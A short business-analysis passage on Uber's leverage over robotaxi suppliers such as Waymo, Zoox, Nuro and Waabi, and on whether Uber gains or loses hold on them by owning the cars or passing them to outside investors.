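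Uber's main reply is that suppliers with their own apps will still want the extra trips it brings, and it hopes to have so many suppliers that losing any one of them matters little. That would work best if suppliers left at random, but the one most likely to leave has the best cars and the most loyal riders, so its departure would hurt Uber more than that supplier's share of the fleet suggests. Still, a supplier leaving Uber in a city where four good competitors remained on the app would have a harder time than Waymo will have in Austin, where Uber will have no other robotaxis to offer until Waymo's own app is open.

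Owning cars would give Uber a stronger hold on its suppliers than shares or milestones, because a software company that left would have to start again without cars. But Szumski fears that owning them would hurt Uber's profits. Waymo and Zoox cost Uber little and can leave easily. Nuro and Waabi would find it harder to leave, but they need Uber's money first. If Uber passes the cars to outside investors, it will save capital but may lose some of its hold on suppliers, since a fund that owns 10,000 robotaxis will want them to work for whichever app pays it the most.
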